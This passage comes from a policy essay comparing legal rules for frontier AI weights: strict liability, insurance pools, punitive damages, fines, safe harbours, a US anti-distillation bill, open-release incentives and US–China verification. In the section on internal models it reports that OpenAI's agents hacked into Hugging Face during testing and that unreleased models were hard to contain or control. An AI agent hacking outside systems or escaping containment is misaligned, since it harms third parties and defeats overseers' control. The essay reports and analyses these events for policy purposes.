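Under strict liability, a firm able to pay the full $10 billion would spend $200 million on the security, because doing so would save it 4 percent of $10 billion, or $400 million. But a firm with only $2 billion to lose can go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. The security would save that firm only 4 percent of $2 billion, or $80 million, so it wouldn't buy it. A firm would need at least $5 billion to lose for the security to cover its cost.

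Negligence gives this firm a slightly stronger incentive. A court that knew the figures should find the firm negligent if it refused to spend $200 million to prevent $400 million of expected harm. If the firm buys the security, it owes nothing even when a theft succeeds, so it avoids the whole 5 percent chance of paying instead of four-fifths of it. Avoiding that risk is worth $100 million to the $2 billion firm, which is still less than the security costs, but a firm with $4 billion would now break even. The drawback is that when a firm buys the security, victims bear the remaining 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss.

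The largest labs are worth far more than $5 billion, so ordinary liability could work on them unless the disaster caused much more damage than that. Arnold suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers, which would apply it where it works best but exempt the firms with the least to lose.

#### Insurance

A law could require every developer of a frontier model to insure against the full $10 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $500 million a year without the extra security and $100 million with it. The $2 billion firm would save $400 million in premiums by spending $200 million on security. This works only if the insurer inspects each developer's security and adjusts the premium to match, because a firm that is charged the same either way again has no reason to spend the money.

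Nuclear power already has a system like this. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Liability stops at that cap, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability holds operators liable for damage from stolen nuclear material, although it bars claims more than 20 years after the theft and exempts damage caused by armed conflict.

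Five AI labs could form a similar pool and each pay $2 billion towards any $10 billion disaster. One lab's security would still save that lab only $80 million, but it would also save each of the other four $80 million. The labs would therefore have good reason to insist on one another's security and inspect it, if they could do so without giving away secrets or breaking competition law. A cap on their total liability would weaken this incentive. If the five together owed no more than $4 billion, one lab's security would save them $160 million in total, less than it costs.

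Insurers may not want to cover harm from stolen models. They have no record of past thefts to base prices on, and one stolen model could produce thousands of claims at once. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, which are among the hardest for labs to stop. A government could cover what insurers refuse, but then taxpayers would bear much of the risk and the government would have to inspect the labs.

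#### Punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company can't fully pay for a disaster whose damages exceed its assets, but it can pay for smaller incidents that show it was risking one. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for those smaller incidents to reflect the disaster that might have happened.

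If one theft in five instead did $50 billion of harm and the other four did $100 million each, the average would still be about $10 billion. A firm with $10 billion to lose would pay about $2.1 billion per theft on average, and the security would save it $83 million. If courts charged it the full $10 billion after the smaller thefts as well, the security would save it $400 million, and the firm would buy it. The firm with $2 billion would still save at most $80 million, because a court can't take more than the firm has.

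Existing law would not allow awards that large. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. After a $100 million theft, the total award would usually be no more than $1 billion, and the richer firm's saving would rise only to $112 million. Most states also reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

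#### Fines and safe harbours

A regulator can fine a company for bad security before anyone steals anything. Even a fine small enough for the firm to pay can influence its decision if the fine is likely. If strict liability already applied, the $2 billion firm would buy the security if doing so saved it more than $120 million a year in expected fines. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover reaches that figure for a company with $4 billion in sales, assuming the regulator always catches it. California's $1 million maximum is far too low. But fines don't compensate the hospitals unless the law requires the money to go into a fund for victims.

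A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets stated requirements. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, offers developers conditional immunity from civil liability for their systems' errors. A safe harbour for developers whose models are stolen could depend on passing an inspection at a chosen security level. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, which they would not under strict liability or a vague duty of reasonable care. But a developer that had passed would have little reason to do more, and people harmed by a model stolen later would get no compensation from the developer.

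| Rule | Would a careful developer pay? | Would the $2 billion firm buy the security? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | No |
| Negligence | No | No |
| Strict liability with a safe harbour | Not if it met the conditions | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the full harm | Its insurer would | Yes, if the premium reflected its security |
| Strict liability plus fines for poor security | Yes, for harm | Yes, if it expected to avoid more than $120 million a year in fines |

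### Objections to making developers pay

No company can reliably keep out a determined state. The same $200 million might lower such an attacker's chance of stealing the model only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. That would prevent only $50 million of expected harm, so a court shouldn't call a company careless for refusing to spend the money. Under a negligence rule the company would pay nothing, which answers the objection but leaves the victims uncompensated.

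Strict liability would make the company pay for a theft that it couldn't have prevented at a sensible cost. The Alaska judges would reply that the company chose to create the danger and the victims didn't. The company could also still reduce the risk in other ways, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights or delaying a dangerous model until it had better defences. This is a reasonable argument for making the company bear the loss. However, governments are supposed to defend companies against foreign spies, so there is also a case for sharing the cost. The company could pay up to a fixed sum and the public could pay the rest.

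Liability may also make companies secretive. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* pointed out that negligence rules can discourage a company from looking for risks, because its research might later be evidence that it knew about them. Strict liability removes that worry, since the company pays whether or not it knew about the risk. But a company that discovers a theft has a reason to keep quiet under either rule, especially if nobody could otherwise trace the harm back to it.

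Tsalidis addresses part of this by letting a court presume that missing records would have counted against the developer. A law could also penalise a developer more heavily for reporting a theft late than for the theft itself, or offer a safe harbour only to companies that report promptly. American law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for theft reports would let a developer warn the government without the report being used against it in such lawsuits, and victims could still gather their own evidence.

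The hardest objection to answer is that victims may be unable to prove which model was used to harm them. If a gang runs stolen weights on its own machines, the developer has no logs of it. The malware linked to Alibaba's model was unusually easy to trace because it contained the model's name.

Even if the hospitals could prove that the gang used Heron, they would still have to show that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose the gang succeeds 9 times in 100 with the models already available to it and 12 times with Heron. Heron accounts for 3 of the 12 successes, so there is a 25 percent chance that the attack on any one victim would have failed without it. Under the ordinary civil standard, which requires more than 50 percent, all 12 victims would lose. As open models catch up with Heron, that chance would fall further.

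A legislature could let each victim recover 25 percent of its loss instead. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), where women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug couldn't tell which company had made it. The court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. But a court can estimate market share from sales, whereas nobody has good figures for how much a stolen model helps a criminal. Fines for poor security avoid this problem because the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt.

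### Pursuing the copiers instead

Congress has so far shown more interest in punishing foreign companies that copy American models than in making developers pay. Two Michigan Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or DAAMTA. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

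The bill would have the government identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to put later offenders on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. The bill also covers foreign businesses that sell fraudulent accounts for accessing American models. Developers could choose to share information confidentially with the Commerce Department, which would publish advice on preventing attacks.

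Despite its title, the bill is mainly about distillation. It defines an extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model, and its conditions concern improper ways of querying the model. This definition would probably not cover the gang that copied Heron's weights from a server and simply ran them.

FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, supports the bill partly because distillation lets Chinese companies get around the controls on advanced chips. That is plausible, though distillation also takes computing power. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that slowing Chinese developers would give American ones more time to make their models safe. This benefit depends on American developers using the time for safety work.

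Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, also supports the bill but thinks its definition of an attacker is too broad. Breaking a company's terms of service can be enough to meet it, and companies write those terms themselves and change them often. Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence against each listed organisation and explicit protection for academic and security research. These changes would weaken the bill very little, since the campaigns that worry Congress involve thousands of fraudulent accounts.

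DAAMTA had not become law by early December 2026. In October, a bipartisan group introduced a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

DAAMTA, as introduced, would neither require developers to secure anything nor compensate victims. If the president froze a foreign company's American bank account under the bill, the money would stay frozen rather than go to people harmed by the copied model, who would still have to find someone to sue.

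## How do the three proposals affect one another?

If a law made developers pay for harm from stolen weights but didn't restrict open release, they could avoid liability by publishing the weights. In the 2023 statement to the Senate, Arnold warned that such a law could create "perverse incentives" to publish, since "what has been published openly can’t be stolen". Publishing would make the weights available to every criminal group, rather than only the one that stole them.

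### Publishing to avoid liability

In the earlier cost example, a theft does $10 billion of harm, and security costing $200 million a year cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the developer is strictly liable for theft, a well-guarded closed model costs it $200 million a year in security plus $100 million in expected liability, while an open model costs it nothing under that rule. The table compares the developer's expected yearly cost under different rules.

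| Rule | Closed, well guarded | Closed, poorly guarded | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for theft only | $300 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| Same liability for theft and publication | $300 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Either rule, for a developer too small to be covered | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The $1 billion figure assumes a 10 percent chance each year that someone uses the published weights to do $10 billion of harm. Publishing the model would be cheaper than guarding it only if that chance were below 3 percent. The chance would probably be higher than that if a single gang could do so much damage with the model. Publishing a harmless model would still cost nothing, because nobody would have losses to sue over.

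Arnold's strict liability option covered published weights as well as stolen ones. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) also proposed, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, making developers responsible for all misuse that causes more than a set amount of damage, whether they had released the weights or failed to secure them. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability shouldn't depend on openness. In Choi's view, people who assume open-source developers are immune are relying on a discredited theory that charities can't be sued for the harm they do.

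Equal liability would be hard to enforce, because people harmed with published weights would have as much trouble proving their case as people harmed with stolen ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes hardware and expertise. Much the same groups could use a stolen copy, which is another reason to treat theft and publication alike.

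Limiting liability to the largest developers, as Arnold suggested, would spare small open-source projects. But a large developer liable only for theft would still save $300 million a year by publishing its model, and a small developer would have no legal reason to guard a dangerous one.

Europe's rules contain a milder version of the problem. The code of practice's duty to secure weights ends once the weights are published, and as *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out, neither that duty nor the code's monitoring measures address the risks that follow. The developer would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks after publishing.

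### What giving a model away costs

Companies can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. Suppose Heron, the imaginary frontier model, earns $1 billion a year as a closed model and would earn $200 million as an open one, through support contracts and the developer's reputation. Publishing it would save $300 million but lose $800 million, so the developer would keep it closed. Once better models arrive, Heron might earn only $400 million as a closed model. Publishing would then lose $200 million and still save $300 million, leaving the developer $100 million better off.

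*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study a similar choice. A developer decides how open to make its model, another company may then adapt the model, and a regulator charges a penalty if the model isn't open enough. With no penalty, developers of stronger models generally prefer to keep them fully closed, because these models earn plenty without anyone else's improvements. In the paper's equations, stronger models also require a larger penalty to move them from fully closed to fully open, other things being equal.

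A theft rule's incentive to publish is weakest for the models that earn the most, which is fairly reassuring because these will often be the most capable ones. The incentive is stronger for a company that makes its money from something else, such as chips or advertising, and for an ageing model that is still well ahead of any public one. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer may also open its product just enough to avoid the penalty. Under a theft rule, that would mean publishing the weights but not the training data or code, which would give attackers what they need but give researchers less than they want.

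### Dangerous models that stay inside

A ban on release removes this way out, but companies could still build dangerous models and use them internally. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

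OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to do more security work. The two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to show what their thousands of colleagues think, but neither company disputed their description of the models in its reply.

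Anthropic's reply is also a good argument against relying on a release ban. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during testing, before a release ban would have applied.

Companies can also get a lot of use out of models they never sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions, and the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so the model isn't evidence of a hidden superintelligence. But if a ban stopped the company from selling its best model, it would have more reason to use that model to build the next one.

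An unreleased model is easier to isolate than one with customers. Heavy internal use would reduce this advantage, because an agent that writes a company's software needs access to much of the company's work. Lawmakers could address the gap by covering internal use directly, as SB 1047 would have done.

### Restricting release makes theft more tempting

Restricting the release of frontier models strengthens the case for a security duty, because criminals and rival states that can't download the weights will have more reason to steal them. Suppose a restriction doubled the yearly chance of a theft in the cost example, to 10 percent without the extra security and 2 percent with it. The same $200 million would then prevent $800 million of expected harm a year instead of $400 million.

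It also depends on that security, because a single leak can make the weights available to everyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicted that leaks would be frequent, since the files were small and easy to share. Publicly known leaks have not been frequent so far. The best-known cases are still the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, and today's largest models are harder to move.

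A ban on development goes further than a ban on deployment because it leaves no new weights above the limit to steal. It wouldn't protect models that companies had already built, which would become more valuable to thieves if nobody could legally train a better one. Regulators would also have to act before training finished, because a model that fails a test after training can already be stolen. Product launches are public, but training can go on for months in a closed building.

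A measurement taken during training could help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on development, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among eight options. Developers can measure perplexity at any point in a training run. But the score depends on the test text, and later training by trial and error can make a model much better at a dangerous task without improving its perplexity.

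### Who can comply, and who gains power

None of these laws would bind a developer the courts can't reach. Chinese labs could keep publishing open-weight models, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a gang with no assets. The April 2026 paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that liability gives commercial actors incentives but does not address non-commercial misuse.

Compliance also costs small firms more in proportion to their size. Security that costs $200 million a year takes 1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 40 percent at one with $500 million. Laws can exempt smaller firms, and California's SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties, but a small firm may own a dangerous model, perhaps one distilled from a larger company's.

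Defenders of open models argue that these rules would concentrate power. If only a few companies could afford to build frontier models, and nobody could publish one, those companies would decide who used the technology and on what terms. Some people in Mills' report want frontier intelligence to stay inside the top companies, with outsiders using it through products. The public would then rely on executives who, according to employees in the same report, may choose profits over safety.

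One reply is that publishing weights isn't the only way to share AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* looks at other ways to pursue the aims of openness, and Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is "neither all or nothing nor inherently good or evil", so the law can treat a model's components differently. A company might publish its test results and let outside researchers study a model on the company's computers, while keeping the weights private. Kapoor and colleagues also observed that open weights do little to reduce the control that a few companies have over chips.

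This reply works well for research and ordinary customers but less well for control, because a company can withdraw the access it grants. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June because of a government order. Publishing the weights is the only arrangement here that neither a company nor a government can reverse, and this permanence is its main attraction as well as its main danger.

The objection is strongest against a ban on release that lets companies keep using the forbidden models themselves, because only those companies would benefit from them. It is much weaker against a ban on development, which would stop the largest companies too. Liability limited to large developers would, if anything, favour their smaller rivals.

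### What needs agreement between countries

A country can protect its own labs' weights without a treaty, and will benefit regardless of what other countries do. A release restriction in one country gains only a few months if developers elsewhere keep publishing. A development ban most needs international agreement, because a rival state could build the system everyone else has given up.

Anthropic wrote in June that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments would have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for binding regulation.

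The United States and China have agreed on much less. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that their September summit produced the AI incident channel and a plan for a dialogue in November. The dialogue was to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. None of these agreements limits what a lab may train or publish. Shared testing methods could be useful later,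 though, since two governments can't agree on a capability limit if they measure capability differently.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The pact would depend on verification, because each side would need enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

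*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training compute and restrict dangerous research. Members would track AI chips and verify how they are used, and people would keep access to current AI applications.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how such checks might work. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and check no further if there were too few for a large training run. In bigger centres, they could rerun part of the declared work to see whether it matched the records. If 5 percent of the records were false, rerunning 60 randomly chosen pieces of work would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.95^60). But these reruns can't reveal undeclared chips.

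A developer could also cheat by splitting a training run across small data centres. A week-long run of 10^25 operations needs 53,000 older chips. If inspectors ignored centres with fewer than 1,000 chips, the developer could spread the run across about 54 centres and escape notice, provided the connections between them didn't slow the work too much. Inspectors could lower the cut-off, but they would then have far more centres to visit.

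*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, offers some hope of common ground. It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Relying on them in an agreement today would be a considerable risk.

A pact against open release would be easier to check than a development ban, because anyone can see when a company publishes its weights, though not always who is behind an anonymous upload. Checking a development ban could also conflict with protecting weights from theft, because inspectors from a rival country would want to enter buildings that a lab is trying to close to that country's spies. Any agreement would have to let inspectors check how chips are used without letting them copy a model.

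Combining the rules closes some of the gaps that each would leave alone.

| Rules in force | Training | Release | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development ban | Stops above the limit, if regulators notice in time | Nothing new above the limit to publish; other models unrestricted | Fewer future targets, but no duty to guard existing weights |
| Release restriction | Continues | Dangerous models stay unpublished | Theft becomes more tempting, with no duty to prevent it |
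| Liability for theft | Continues, at a higher cost | Developers gain by publishing | Better at firms with enough to lose |
| Development ban and release restriction | Stops above the limit | Dangerous models below the limit stay unpublished | No duty to guard what remains |
| Development ban and theft liability | Stops above the limit | Developers gain by publishing models below the limit | Better for models that stay closed |
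| Release restriction and theft liability | Continues, including for dangerous internal models | Publication is no longer a way to avoid liability | Better, though theft is more tempting |
| All three | Stops above the limit | Dangerous models below the limit stay unpublished | Better for the closed models that remain |
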